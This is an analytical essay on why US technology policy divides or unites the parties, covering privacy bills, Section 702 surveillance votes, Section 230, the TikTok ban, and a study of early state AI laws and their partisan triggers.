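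The party gap in that vote was slightly negative, because every Republican on the committee who voted supported the bill and two Democrats voted against it. Democrats also did most to stop the bill. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, said it did not protect consumers as well as California's law, and she did not bring it to the floor. Maria Cantwell of Washington, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement provisions were too weak.

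In April 2024 Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House committee, announced a new version, the American Privacy Rights Act. It kept preemption but gave individuals more power to sue. This time Republicans were the main obstacle. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate committee, and the party's House leaders objected to the private lawsuits. To win them over, McMorris Rodgers removed sections on discrimination and automated decisions. Civil rights groups and some Democrats withdrew their support as a result, and the House leaders were still not satisfied. She cancelled the committee's vote in June, shortly before it was due to begin.

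These failures differed from the 2017 repeal. Each bill had sponsors and opponents in both parties, and neither reached a floor vote that could have divided Congress along party lines, so a count of roll calls would miss almost all of the dispute. Compromise is difficult because a change that attracts one group tends to lose another. A stronger right to sue pleases Cantwell but alienates Cruz, while weaker preemption pleases California but removes companies' main reason to accept a law at all.

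The drafting became more partisan in 2025, when Republicans controlled both chambers. In February the new chairman of the House committee, Brett Guthrie, set up a working group of nine Republicans and no Democrats to prepare another bill. Republicans could pass a bill through the House on their own but would need Democratic votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. Senate Democrats would have little reason to support a draft with broad preemption and no private lawsuits.

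### The states agree on a weaker law

State legislatures have had far less trouble passing privacy laws. By the end of 2025 about twenty states had general privacy laws, including Democratic states such as California and Connecticut and Republican states such as Utah and Texas. California's legislature passed its law unanimously in 2018, as did Utah's in 2022. The unanimous vote in California was partly due to pressure from a property developer, Alastair Mactaggart, who had gathered enough signatures to put a stricter measure on the ballot and agreed to withdraw it if the legislature acted in time.

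State legislators do not have to settle the question of preemption, since they cannot override other states' laws. They have also mostly avoided the dispute over whether people can sue by leaving enforcement to public officials. California's law is the main exception among the general privacy laws, and it lets people sue only over certain data breaches.

Vermont's legislature tried to go further in 2024, passing a bill that would have let people sue some large companies that misused their data. The Republican governor, Phil Scott, vetoed it and named the right to sue among his reasons. The House voted to override him, but the Senate, where Democrats had a large majority, did not. So the states do agree, but partly because most of their laws require little of companies. Nearly all of these laws rely on opt-out consent for ordinary browsing data, which is much closer to what Pai wanted in 2016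 than to the rules Congress repealed.

### A comparison with Europe

The European Parliament's vote on the General Data Protection Regulation suggests that protecting personal data from companies is not naturally a left-wing cause. The regulation limits how companies and most public bodies may use personal data. On 12 March 2014 the Parliament, whose members range from communists to the far right, passed its version 621–10, with 22 abstentions. Jan Philipp Albrecht, a German Green, had steered it through, and the main conservative group voted for it.

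On the same day, the Parliament voted only 371–276 for a companion law on how the police and courts handle personal data. Data protection rules that bound the police were much more contentious than those that mostly bound companies.

The 621–10 vote somewhat overstates how much members agreed. They had proposed nearly 4,000 amendments, and negotiators had spent months merging them, so the worst disagreements were settled before the vote. Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance in 2013 had also made data protection popular, and many of the companies with most to lose were American. Even so, a majority that large is hard to reconcile with the idea that left and right inevitably disagree about privacy.

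The regulation also contains both features that have blocked a law in Congress. It applies directly in every member country, largely replacing national rules, and lets individuals sue for compensation. But European companies had less reason to fear the lawsuits. Mass claims were rare in most of Europe, the loser usually pays the winner's legal costs, and the regulation sets no fixed payment per violation, unlike the Illinois law under which Facebook paid $650 million.

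## Issues on which the parties changed places

Democrats wanted stricter rules for companies than Republicans did in the disputes over net neutrality and internet privacy, but this pattern does not hold for government surveillance, social media posts or TikTok. On each of these issues, leading politicians adopted a position that they or their party had recently opposed, usually after the presidency changed hands or when the rules applied to somebody else.

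### Warrants for searching Americans' messages

In surveillance disputes, stricter rules are those that limit the government more. Most of the recent votes concern Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress first approved in 2008. It lets intelligence agencies collect the calls and messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies. If an American writes to one of those foreigners, the agencies get those messages too. The FBI can then search the collection for a particular American, for instance by email address, without a warrant from a judge. Privacy campaigners want to require one.

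The table shows the share of each party's House members who voted for the stricter side, by opposing renewal, requiring a warrant or ending a programme. The gaps are calculated from unrounded figures, and the 2026 percentages do not account for any independents.

| Vote | President | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, against renewing Section 702 | Obama | 60% | 3% | 57 |
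| 2013, to end bulk collection of phone records | Obama | 57% | 41% | 16 |
| 2018, to require a warrant | Trump | 69% | 25% | 45 |
| 2024, to require a warrant | Biden | 40% | 60% | −20 |
| April 2026, against a three-year renewal | Trump | 80% | 10% | 70 |
| June 2026, against a short renewal | Trump | 97% | 9% | 88 |

House Democrats voted against renewal in 2012 by 111 to 74, although a Democratic president supported it, and ProPublica's *House Vote 569* shows that only seven Republicans opposed it. Most Democrats were therefore not simply trusting a president of their own party, and whatever later made the parties change places had not yet taken effect.

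The 2013 vote followed Edward Snowden's disclosure that the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting the phone records of hundreds of millions of Americans. Justin Amash, a Michigan Republican, proposed an amendment to stop the collection, but it failed 205–217. TheBlaze (2013) reported that 111 Democrats and 94 Republicans supported the amendment despite opposition from the Obama administration and the Republican leadership. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Fractured Consensus Seen in House Vote on Surveillance*, doubted that any intelligence programme could last long with 49% of the House against it. Congress ended the bulk collection two years later.

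Between 2018 and 2024 the parties swapped sides on FISA surveillance. Under Trump, House Democrats supported a warrant requirement by 125 to 55, according to The Intercept (2018). Under Biden they opposed a similar one by 126 to 84, and it failed on a 212–212 tie (Communications Daily, *House Approves FISA Extension as Warrant Provision Narrowly Fails*, 2024). The Washington Times (2024) calculated that opposition to renewing the law also shifted, from 65% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans in 2018 to under 30% of Democrats and over 40% of Republicans in 2024.

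Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, who campaigns for a warrant requirement, told the newspaper that Biden was the main reason Democrats had switched. His officials had stood outside the chamber telling Democrats how he wanted them to vote. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute gave more weight to a speech by Nancy Pelosi, and asked why she had supported the requirement under Obama but not under Biden. But Pelosi had also voted against it in 2018, when Trump was president, so loyalty to a Democratic president does not explain her position well.

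*House Passes Section 702 Reauthorization* (Marquis and Reynolds, 2024) traces Trump's hostility to FISA back to the FBI's mishandled surveillance of Carter Page, an associate of his 2016 campaign. The FBI had monitored Page under a part of FISA other than Section 702, but many on the right took the episode as proof that the government was using its powers against political opponents. In April 2024 Trump called on Congress to "kill" FISA, and 19 House Republicans then helped block debate on the renewal.

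Two years later Trump was president again and wanted the law renewed, citing the military operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Calls on Congress to Pass 18-Month Spy Powers Extension* (2026). In April, 42 Democrats voted for a three-year renewal and only 22 Republicans voted against it, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Backs Controversial Spy Powers Law After Several Tries* (2026). About four times as many Republicans had opposed renewal in 2024. Only one general election came between the two votes, so most of the change must have come from returning members who changed their minds. QOSHE's *Trump support for warrantless spy powers leading to FISA flips* (2026), a repost of an article in The Hill, describes reversals in both parties.

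The arguments for the Section 702 programme also passed from Democrats to Republicans. In 2024 Biden's White House said that nothing could mitigate the "extensive harms" of a warrant requirement. In June 2026 the Republican leadership circulated warnings from the Joint Chiefs of Staff in *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (Senate Republican Leader, 2026).

Some members kept their positions. Ron Wyden, the Oregon Democrat who blocked the 2006 telecoms bill over net neutrality, has pressed for limits on surveillance under presidents of both parties. Richard Durbin, the second-ranking Senate Democrat, sought a warrant requirement under Biden and argued for one again under Trump, complaining in the Congressional Record that the administration wanted a "no-strings-attached extension". Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, still voted against an extension in 2026 because it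 did not require the FBI to get a warrant.

### The objection to Bill Pulte

The June 2026 vote was a response to Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing official and loyalist, as acting director of national intelligence, not to Trump's return in general. Until then, Congress had kept Section 702 going with short extensions. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, had fought the warrant requirement two years earlier. But he now pointed out that Pulte could in theory search for information about Americans, and called the power "a machine gun in the hand of a 5-year-old". Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports that the choice hardened opposition even among the Democrats who had supported the programme most firmly. The Senate had already failed to extend the law, with seven Republicans joining the Democrats, according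 to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026).

Section 702 expired on 12 June, though existing court orders allow collection to continue until 17 March 2027. By November, Himes and Mark Warner, his counterpart in the Senate, were again seeking a renewal before the new Congress took office. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) describes the collapse in Democratic support as temporary. The 88-point gap in June therefore probably overstates how far Democrats had moved on surveillance itself, since many were objecting to one man's appointment.

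### How voters moved

In January 2006, under George W. Bush, 75% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats said it was acceptable for the NSA to monitor some calls and emails without court approval. In June 2013, under Obama, 52% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats said the NSA's tracking of phone records was acceptable. Pew Research Center's *Majority Views NSA Phone Tracking as Acceptable Anti-terror Tactic* (2013) found that the share of all Americans who found the surveillance acceptable rose only from 51% to 56%, because the parties moved in opposite directions.

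The comparison is complicated because the two questions described different programmes. The 2006 question was about listening to people "suspected of involvement with terrorism" without a court's approval, while the 2013 question was about tracking the calls of millions of people under secret court orders. A Democrat who cared most about court approval could consistently reject the first and accept the second. A Republican who wanted the government to monitor only suspects could do the reverse. But it would be quite a coincidence if such principles had moved each party towards its own president.

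In July 2013, just before the House voted on Amash's amendment, Pew Research Center (2013) asked about the government's collection of phone and internet data. Democrats approved by 57% to 36%, and Republicans disapproved by 50% to 44%. House members split the other way, with most Democrats voting to end the phone records programme and most Republicans voting to keep it. Members of Congress may have been defending positions they had held since the Bush years, whereas the public had no voting record to defend and could more easily judge the programme by who was running it.

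Republican concern about government surveillance halved between 2014, under Obama, and 2017, under Trump. Over the same period, the share of Democrats who said the government went too far rose only from 48% to 50%, according to YouGov, but the share who called surveillance a justified way to combat terrorism fell from 30% to 16%. YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (June 2026) found that 59% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans thought the government went too far. The Republican figure was almost the same as in 2017.

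Opinion on surveillance depends on more than the president's party. A 2023 poll, taken under Biden, found that 28% of adults supported listening to calls outside the United States without a warrant and 44% opposed it. In a SecurityWeek report on that poll, Carter Burwell, a former lawyer for a Republican senator, attributed his party's growing distrust of surveillance to the rise of its libertarian wing over the previous five to ten years, a period that includes all of Trump's first term. Some Republican distrust outlasted Biden's presidency. Only 17% of Republicans wanted to renew Section 702 without reforms in a March 2026 poll for Demand Progress, which campaigns against the programme.

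### Which agency is asking

YouGov's 2026 survey also asked how often technology companies should hand over customers' data when each of four agencies requests it. All four agencies were under the same president, so a change of power cannot explain differences in how people answered about them. The table shows the share who said "rarely" or "never".

| Agency requesting the data | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
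|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) | 59% | 21% | 38 |
| Drug Enforcement Administration | 43% | 22% | 21 |
| FBI | 33% | 19% | 14 |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | 34% | 41% | −7 |

Democrats were far more protective of customers' data when the request came from immigration officers (ICE), but Republicans were slightly more protective when it came from public health officials. The Republicans' seven-point lead is close to sampling error in a survey with about 350 Democrats and 280 Republicans, but the contrast with the responses about ICE is not, and a question only about "the government" would have missed it.

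However, people also seem to worry about monitoring of groups other than their own side. In the same survey, 45% of Republicans and 41% of Democrats accepted government monitoring of gun owners' online activity, although gun owners lean strongly Republican. Perhaps Republicans did not expect the Trump administration to do anything alarming with the information. A year earlier, YouGov (2025) had found that 72% of Republicans accepted monitoring of political activists and 56% accepted monitoring of journalists. It also found that 74% of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of surveillance, compared with 10% of Democrats.

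### What social media companies may remove

The parties reversed some of their net neutrality positions in the argument over social media posts. The law at issue is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996. The year before, a New York court had ruled that Prodigy, an early online service, was liable for its users' posts because it removed some of them. The ruling gave companies a reason to leave everything up, since a service that removed nothing could avoid liability. Wyden and Christopher Cox, a California Republican, wrote Section 230 to fix this. It generally shields websites from liability for what their users post and also protects them when they remove material in good faith. The House approved their amendment 420–4.

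By 2020 both presidential candidates wanted to abolish Section 230's liability protection for online platforms. Joe Biden said in January that the government should revoke it immediately, because Facebook was spreading statements it knew to be false. In December Donald Trump vetoed the annual defence bill partly because it did not repeal Section 230, and Congress overrode him. Democrats mostly complained that platforms left up too much harmful material, while Republicans mostly complained that they removed too many conservative posts.

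Politicians could agree that Section 230 needed reform while wanting opposite results. Repealing the first part of the law would expose companies to lawsuits over what users post, so they would probably remove more. Narrowing the second part would expose them to lawsuits over what they take down, so they would probably remove less.

Facebook and Twitter suspended Trump after his supporters attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Republicans in Florida and Texas passed laws that year to restrict what platforms could remove. Florida's law set fines of up to $250,000 a day for banning a candidate for statewide office. The Texas law prohibited platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint. Legislators in both states compared platforms to common carriers, a classification that Republicans had opposed for internet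 providers for a decade.

Democrats reversed themselves too, though less completely. They had argued that Comcast should carry all lawful content without favouritism, but they wanted Facebook to use its judgement and remove more content. In 2022, California's Democratic legislature passed a law that required platforms to report how they handled hate speech and disinformation. X, formerly Twitter, challenged the law, and the state agreed in 2025 to drop the main reporting requirements.

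The Democratic positions can reasonably be reconciled, because an internet provider mostly transmits what customers request, whereas a social media company chooses which posts to show. Treating Facebook as a common carrier but not Comcast is harder to defend, since customers often have less choice of internet provider than of social network. Brett Kavanaugh took the opposite view from Texas in both disputes. As an appeals court judge in 2017, he argued that net neutrality rules violated internet providers' freedom of speech, and on the Supreme Court in 2024 he joined a ruling that gave platforms similar protection.

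Florida's legislators were less consistent. Their law originally exempted companies that owned large theme parks in the state, which protected Disney. After Disney criticised another Florida law in 2022, one limiting classroom discussion of sexual orientation, the legislature removed the exemption.

### The Supreme Court and the position in 2026

The Supreme Court considered the Florida and Texas laws together in *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided on 1 July 2024. All nine justices agreed to send the cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered, such as direct messages and online marketplaces. A majority also said that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about which posts to show in its main feed, and that a state may not override those choices to achieve what it considers a better balance of opinion. After this ruling, courts are unlikely to uphold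 the central parts of the Texas law, at least for feeds like Facebook's.

Section 230 remains in force in 2026, and senators of both parties want to repeal it. In December 2025 the Republican Lindsey Graham and the Democrat Richard Durbin introduced a bill to end it after two years, hoping the deadline would force Congress to agree on a replacement. The parties would still have to decide whether the replacement should encourage platforms to remove more content or less.

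In 2018, 40% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans told Pew that the government should restrict false information online, even at some cost to freedom of information. By 2021, after the pandemic and the disputed presidential election, the figures were 65% and 28%, and in 2023 they were 70% and 39%. Between 2018 and 2023 the party gap grew from 3 points to 31, almost entirely because Democrats changed. Much of the Democratic increase probably came while Trump was still in office, so it is hard to explain simply as people trusting their own president with more power.

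Changes of ownership also affect how people see a platform. Elon Musk, who later became one of Trump's largest donors, bought Twitter in October 2022. *A lot of Democrats might agree with Trump about TikTok* (Soler and Schaffner 2025) notes that Republican approval of the platform then rose sharply while Democratic support fell sharply. A platform's owner can evidently affect how partisans see it, much as the president can affect how they see an agency.

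### Trump's change of mind on TikTok

The proposed TikTok ban is an unusually good test of whether voters follow a leader who reverses himself. In 2020 Trump's administration tried to ban the video app, arguing that the Chinese government could use its data to track or blackmail Americans. In March 2024, while running for president again, Trump opposed a ban, saying it would help Facebook.

Congress was then considering a bill to ban TikTok unless ByteDance, its Chinese parent company, sold it. Six days after Trump first posted his objection, the House passed the bill 352–65. Republicans voted for it by 197 to 15 and Democrats by 155 to 50, a party gap of −17. So Trump's new position had little effect on Republicans in Congress, even though he was about to become their nominee. A revised version of the bill became law in April as part of a foreign aid package.

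Public support for a TikTok ban had been falling for a year. The Sun Journal reports that Republican support in Pew's surveys fell from 60% in March 2023 to 50% that autumn, even as Republican leaders campaigned for a ban. By early 2025 it had fallen to 39%. Over the whole period, national support fell from 50% to 34%, according to Pew Research Center's *Fewer Americans now support TikTok ban* (2025), and Democratic support fell from 43% to 30%, according to The Hill's *Support for TikTok ban plunged over past 2 years*.

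About half of the 21-point decline among Republicans came before Trump changed his mind, so his reversal cannot have caused that part. There was also a 13-point decline among Democrats, who were unlikely to follow a cue from him. His reversal probably explains at most 11 points of the Republican decline, and perhaps as few as eight, the difference between the two parties' declines.

The national figures provide some evidence that Trump's reversal had an effect, because support was falling across the public before it and almost entirely among Republicans afterwards. Between March and autumn 2023, support among all adults fell 12 points, slightly more than among Republicans, so people outside the party must have moved at least as much. After that, national support fell only four more points. Republicans and people who lean towards them are a little under half of adults, so their 11-point decline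 would by itself have lowered the national figure by about five points, which means that everybody else, taken together, hardly moved.

Republicans also came to see the app as less dangerous. The share who called it a major threat to national security fell from 41% in May 2023 to 25% in early 2025, while the Democratic share stayed at about one in five. Geoffrey Cohen's experiments suggested that a cue can change what people think a policy is, and Trump's new position may similarly have changed how Republicans saw TikTok. But some of the change could have come between autumn 2023 and March 2024, before Trump spoke, and Republicans may also have warmed to TikTok once his campaign began using it. Only an experiment that told some Republicans about his new position and not others could isolate its effect.

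Most Republicans did not adopt his position. In the Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey taken before the 2024 election, nearly 70% of Republicans and about half of Democrats favoured banning TikTok unless its owners sold it to an American company. These figures are much higher than Pew's, partly because the survey mentioned a sale and seems to have given people only two choices, while a third of Pew's respondents said they were not sure. In Pew's 2025 survey, support for a ban depended far more on whether someone used TikTok than on their party. 12% of users supported a ban, compared with 45% of non-users.

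The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the TikTok law on 17 January 2025. Trump took office three days later and ordered the government not to enforce it while he looked for a buyer. Some Democrats also wanted a delay, including Ed Markey, who had led the net neutrality campaign in the House. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over TikTok's American business, with Oracle among its main investors and ByteDance keeping just under 20%.

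Soler and Schaffner had predicted that Democrats might come to view TikTok less favourably as it became associated with Trump and his allies. Within days of the sale, California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, announced a review of complaints that the app was suppressing criticism of Trump. The company blamed a power failure at a data centre. Republicans had made similar complaints about Twitter five years earlier.

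### Power, target and principle

Voters' views of the government's power change more readily than their views of what the government should do. In 2025, after Trump returned to office, Gallup's *Record-High 62% Say U.S. Government Has Too Much Power* found that the share of Democrats who thought the government had too much power had risen from 25% to 66% in a year, while the share of Republicans had fallen from 75% to 58%. Gallup also found that 74% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought the government was doing too many things that it should leave to individuals and businesses. Neither party had moved far from its long-run average on that question.

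Support for rules on companies depends mostly on people's lasting views of business and regulation, while support for rules on the government depends more on whether people trust those in charge. Pew Research Center's *Republicans' Views of Justice Department, FBI Rebound* (2025) found that this trust changes too, with Democrats' views of both agencies worsening under Trump. The difference between the two kinds of rules may explain why the parties never switched sides on net neutrality as they did on surveillance, but it does not explain why Republicans softened towards TikTok, which is a company.

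Judging a power by who holds it is not necessarily hypocritical. A search tool is more dangerous in the hands of an official who wants to punish opponents, and Himes could reasonably trust one director of national intelligence and not another. Such differences in trust justify opposing an appointment, but they are a weaker reason to oppose a warrant requirement when one's own party is in office, because the requirement would still apply after the other party took over.

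Many rules for companies give government officials the power to decide whether a company has complied. In September 2025 Brendan Carr, the Republican chairman of the FCC, threatened action against broadcasters over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, and ABC briefly took his programme off the air. Democratic leaders in the House demanded that Carr resign. Ted Cruz disliked Kimmel's remarks and had long accused technology companies of censoring conservatives, but he too objected to Carr's threat because he expected a future Democratic government to use the same power to silence conservatives.

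## Why some technology bills divide the parties and others do not

In 2017 no Republican in the US Senate voted to keep a rule that made internet providers get customers' permission before using their browsing history. Two years later every Republican in Maine's Senate voted for much the same requirement. Since the party and the subject were the same, the difference in votes must come from the proposals or the circumstances in which legislators considered them.

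In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), the political scientists Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff tried to identify why only some technology bills divide the parties by studying the first American state laws on AI, from 2019 to 2022. Congress was doing little about AI in those years and neither party had a settled position on it, so they could watch legislators decide whether to treat a new subject as partisan.

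### Four partisan triggers

A partisan trigger is a feature of a proposal that makes legislators divide by party. Jacobson and colleagues propose four, starting with how a bill's supporters define the problem. Supporters might complain that nobody can see how an algorithm reaches its decisions, which is a fairly new grievance, or that the algorithm discriminates against Black applicants, which revives an old argument about race. The second complaint is more likely to divide the parties because each already has a position on it.

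The choice of policy tool can also divide the parties. Requiring companies to tell people that software will assess them costs the companies little and needs no new officials, while a ban, a licence or a new agency raises familiar arguments about the size of government. Jacobson and colleagues call the lighter tools soft governance and the heavier ones hard governance.

The parties may also divide because of who takes part. When civil rights groups oppose chambers of commerce at a hearing, the dispute looks like many earlier ones between the parties, and legislators can tell from the witness list which side they are supposed to be on. University researchers and companies that ask for regulation are harder to identify with either party.

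The last trigger is the existing policy area a bill belongs to. Areas such as insurance or policing, which political scientists call policy subsystems, each have their own committees, interest groups and habitual arguments. AI could fit into dozens of them. Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for choosing the one with the most favourable politics, for example by presenting a bill on police software as a bill about government technology in general. This differs from the better-known "venue shopping", which means choosing which institution will decide, such as a court instead of a legislature.

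The four triggers are hard to separate in practice. For example, when a bill targets racial bias in insurance, the problem is defined in partisan terms, civil rights groups and insurers come to the hearing, and the parties already disagree about that policy area.

### What 129 legislators said

In December 2021 the researchers emailed 7,355 state legislators. Offices in 44 states completed 129 surveys, a response rate of just under 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample but 54% of all state legislators. The sample included no one from California or Texas, the two most populous states.

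Legislators from both parties gave similar answers to general questions about AI. Overall, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties, and 96% agreed that AI needed careful management. The parties differed on questions about a formal role for government or particular uses of AI.

| Position | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
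| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% | 6 |
| Would support a data privacy law | 70% | 61% | 9 |
| Government should formally regulate AI | 67% | 38% | 29 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in policing | 51% | 18% | 33 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | 36 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in online recommendations | 53% | 48% | 5 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% | −3 |

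Most Republicans who did not want formal regulation still wanted some oversight. Of all Republicans, 53% thought the government should monitor AI and offer incentives without formally regulating it, and 8% wanted companies to regulate themselves. Support for increasing the government's capacity and expertise in AI was 31 percentage points lower among Republicans than among Democrats.

Legislators evidently meant different things by "regulating". If about 65% of Republican legislators wanted to start regulating now, at least a quarter of all Republican legislators wanted to start now without formal regulation. Similarly, many voters had opposed fast lanes in the net neutrality debate but also opposed government regulations to prevent them.

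Because the sample is small, the survey is better evidence of disagreement between the parties than of agreement. With about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, a gap of less than roughly 18 points could easily be chance. The gap on government capacity is well above that, so it is probably real. The gap on privacy was nine points, but the true difference could be anywhere from zero to more than 20, so the survey is weak evidence that the parties agreed on privacy. The respondents were probably also more interested in AI than their colleagues, since they answered an unsolicited survey about it.

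Jacobson and colleagues also looked for patterns in the answers to 12 of the questions, using the 91 legislators who had answered them all. The main pattern, which accounted for 54% of the variation, was a tension between promoting innovation and managing risk, and it had little to do with party. Party was part of a second pattern, which accounted for 21%. Almost a year before the release of ChatGPT, a legislator's party was a poor guide to how much they worried about AI.

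### Five laws in three states

States enacted 19 measures specifically about AI between 2019 and 2022. Most encouraged innovation or set up a body to study AI, and only six imposed any regulation. Jacobson and colleagues examined the votes and testimony for five of the six, treating two Illinois laws on hiring as a single case.

| Law | Main requirement | Who had to comply | Republican legislators |
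|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Open pretrial risk software to public inspection | Developers and users of the software | All in favour |
| Illinois, 2019 | Tell job applicants about AI analysis of video interviews and get consent | Employers | Broadly in favour |
| Illinois, 2021 | Report applicants' race if AI alone decides who gets an in-person interview | Employers | A small group opposed |
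| Colorado, 2021 | Test algorithms for discrimination and report the results | Insurers | Opposed |
| Colorado, 2022 | Pause purchases of facial recognition | Police and public schools | Divided |

Idaho's law covered software that estimates how likely defendants are to miss court or commit another crime if released before trial. Its sponsor, the Republican Greg Chaney, originally wanted proof that the tools were unbiased. At the committee hearing, supporters warned that the software could introduce racial discrimination. Representative Hartgen disputed this, and a lawyer speaking for the state's criminal defence attorneys called the bill a "solution in search of a problem". He thought the existing bail system was unfair to people without money, and that the bill would obstruct efforts to replace it.

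Chaney and his allies then changed their argument. Chaney said there was "no way to know how much weight" the software gave to each factor, whether or not it was biased. The bill narrowly cleared the committee, and he dropped the requirement to prove that the tools were unbiased. The revised bill opened the documents behind the software to the public, with no exception for trade secrets, and the legislature passed it unanimously.

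A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union had also helped to move the discussion away from criminal justice by describing a 2017 lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The case interested legislators who had opposed the bill, because it was an example of software going wrong in their own state government.

The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail bonds, was an unexpected supporter of the bill. These companies lose business when courts release defendants without bail, which risk software makes easier. The coalition's director helped draft the bill and testified for it. Jacobson and colleagues conclude that industries threatened by AI can persuade Republicans to support regulation, and often lobby better than the new companies they are trying to restrain.

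Idaho is a less convincing example of the first trigger than it looks. Chaney dropped both the argument about bias and the test for it, so the final vote does not show which one had caused the opposition. Chaney and Hartgen also both belonged to a Republican supermajority, so Chaney's amendment settled a dispute among Republicans, not one between the parties.

In Illinois, the problem and the policy tool also changed together. The 2019 law required employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse video interviews. Two representatives of the Chamber of Commerce registered support at one hearing, and a Republican legislator praised it as a "personal protection bill". But the Democrat Mary Flowers worried that notification would do little about racial discrimination and might give employers cover to keep using the software.

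The 2021 amendment applied to companies that let AI alone decide which applicants to interview in person. It required them to report to a state department the race and ethnicity of applicants, interviewees and the people they hired. It imposed no fee or licence requirement, and Representative Wheeler, a Republican, described it as "dipping our toe in the water". Other legislators thought it would burden small businesses. A small group of Republicans in each chamber voted no, which was a change from 2019 but hardly a party-line split.

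### The two Colorado laws

Colorado is a better comparison because its legislature considered two AI bills about a year apart. The 2021 bill was meant to stop insurers' algorithms from discriminating against protected groups. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for major changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. The bill passed on a party-line vote, with Republicans against it.

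The 2022 facial recognition bill was stricter than the insurance law, which relied on companies to test themselves and report. The 2022 bill stopped police forces and public schools from acquiring new facial recognition tools while a working group drew up a policy. Yet more Republicans voted for it, including some vocal opponents of the insurance law. Lenient regulation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for agreement between the parties.

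Jacobson and colleagues give much of the credit to the witnesses. All six academic witnesses supported the bill. The only witnesses against it were from a security industry association and Clearview AI, a young company that sells facial recognition software. Users of the technology were divided. A representative of the state's police chiefs favoured a pause, while the director of an information-sharing organisation argued that the tools could improve public safety. Including schools also made the bill look less like another argument about policing.

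The academics may have persuaded some legislators. In the survey, members of both parties ranked academics second among seven groups to listen to on the ethics of AI. But witnesses often testify to legislators who have already made up their minds, and academics may be more interested in facial recognition than in insurance pricing. Colorado's Republicans were not asked in the study why they voted as they did.

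A simpler explanation may be whom each law regulated. The insurance law applied to private companies, while the facial recognition law applied to public bodies. Idaho's law restricted trade secrets, but only for software that helps courts decide who stays in jail. Both laws that imposed reporting duties on private businesses met Republican opposition. The Illinois law of 2019 also covered private businesses and had broad Republican support, but it required little more than notice and consent. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024), a broader study of state AI laws, provides some support for this explanation. According to the introduction to Grossmann's interview with Parinandi, *Making AI policy, are we falling behind or rushing in?*, party alignments help to explain where states adopt consumer protection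 measures on AI, as opposed to economic development measures.

This explanation also has limits. Some Republicans opposed the facial recognition law even though it bound public bodies, and Republicans in the survey were far less worried than Democrats about police use of AI. The surveillance votes also showed that members' willingness to restrict an agency can depend on who runs it. Still, whether a bill binds a business or a public body seems important enough to include in the list of triggers.

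### What enacted laws leave out

Five laws are too few to separate the effects of four causes that tend to occur together. Jacobson and colleagues also studied only bills that became law, which limits what they can conclude about how often the triggers matter. Suppose ten states considered the same insurance bill, the parties divided over it in all ten, and it passed only in the three that Democrats controlled. A study of enacted laws would include those three states and omit the seven where partisan division blocked the bill.

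The study's sample may be skewed because it includes only bills that became law. All three laws that met Republican opposition came from states where Democrats controlled the government and could pass them anyway. In a state with divided government, the Colorado insurance bill would probably have failed and so would not have appeared in the study.

Jacobson and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They chose enacted laws partly because these leave fuller records, and they argue that the same mechanisms would operate in bills that failed. That is plausible, but a mechanism that enacted bills overcame easily might defeat other bills. They also say they cannot tell whether their triggers apply outside AI. Two bills in Congress, one on piracy and one on children's safety, allow a rough test.

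### The piracy bill that both parties abandoned

Lamar Smith, a Texas Republican who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, introduced the Stop Online Piracy Act in October 2011. It targeted foreign websites that offered pirated films and music or counterfeit goods. The Justice Department could have asked a court to order American internet providers to block such a site and search engines to stop linking to it. Copyright owners could have acted to cut off its advertising and payments. Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, sponsored a similar bill in the Senate, where the Judiciary Committee approved it without opposition.

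The bills had support from film studios, record companies, the US Chamber of Commerce and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions. Their opponents were Google and other internet companies, civil liberties groups, and engineers who warned that blocking would make the internet less secure. In Congress, the opponents included Darrell Issa, a California Republican, and Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat. Ron Wyden held up the Senate bill.

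On 18 January 2012, Wikipedia closed its English site for a day and Google covered its logo in protest. ProPublica's count of declared opponents in Congress rose from 31 to 101 in about a day, and its count of supporters fell from 80 to 65. Two days after the protest, Smith and Harry Reid, the Democratic leader of the Senate, shelved their chambers' bills.

The framework explains fairly well why the parties did not divide. Neither party owned the problem of piracy, copyright had long been a bipartisan subject, and each side's supporters included groups that legislators of both parties listened to. However, the tool was among the hardest available, and members of both parties withdrew their support because of it, so a hard tool can evidently defeat a bill without dividing the parties.

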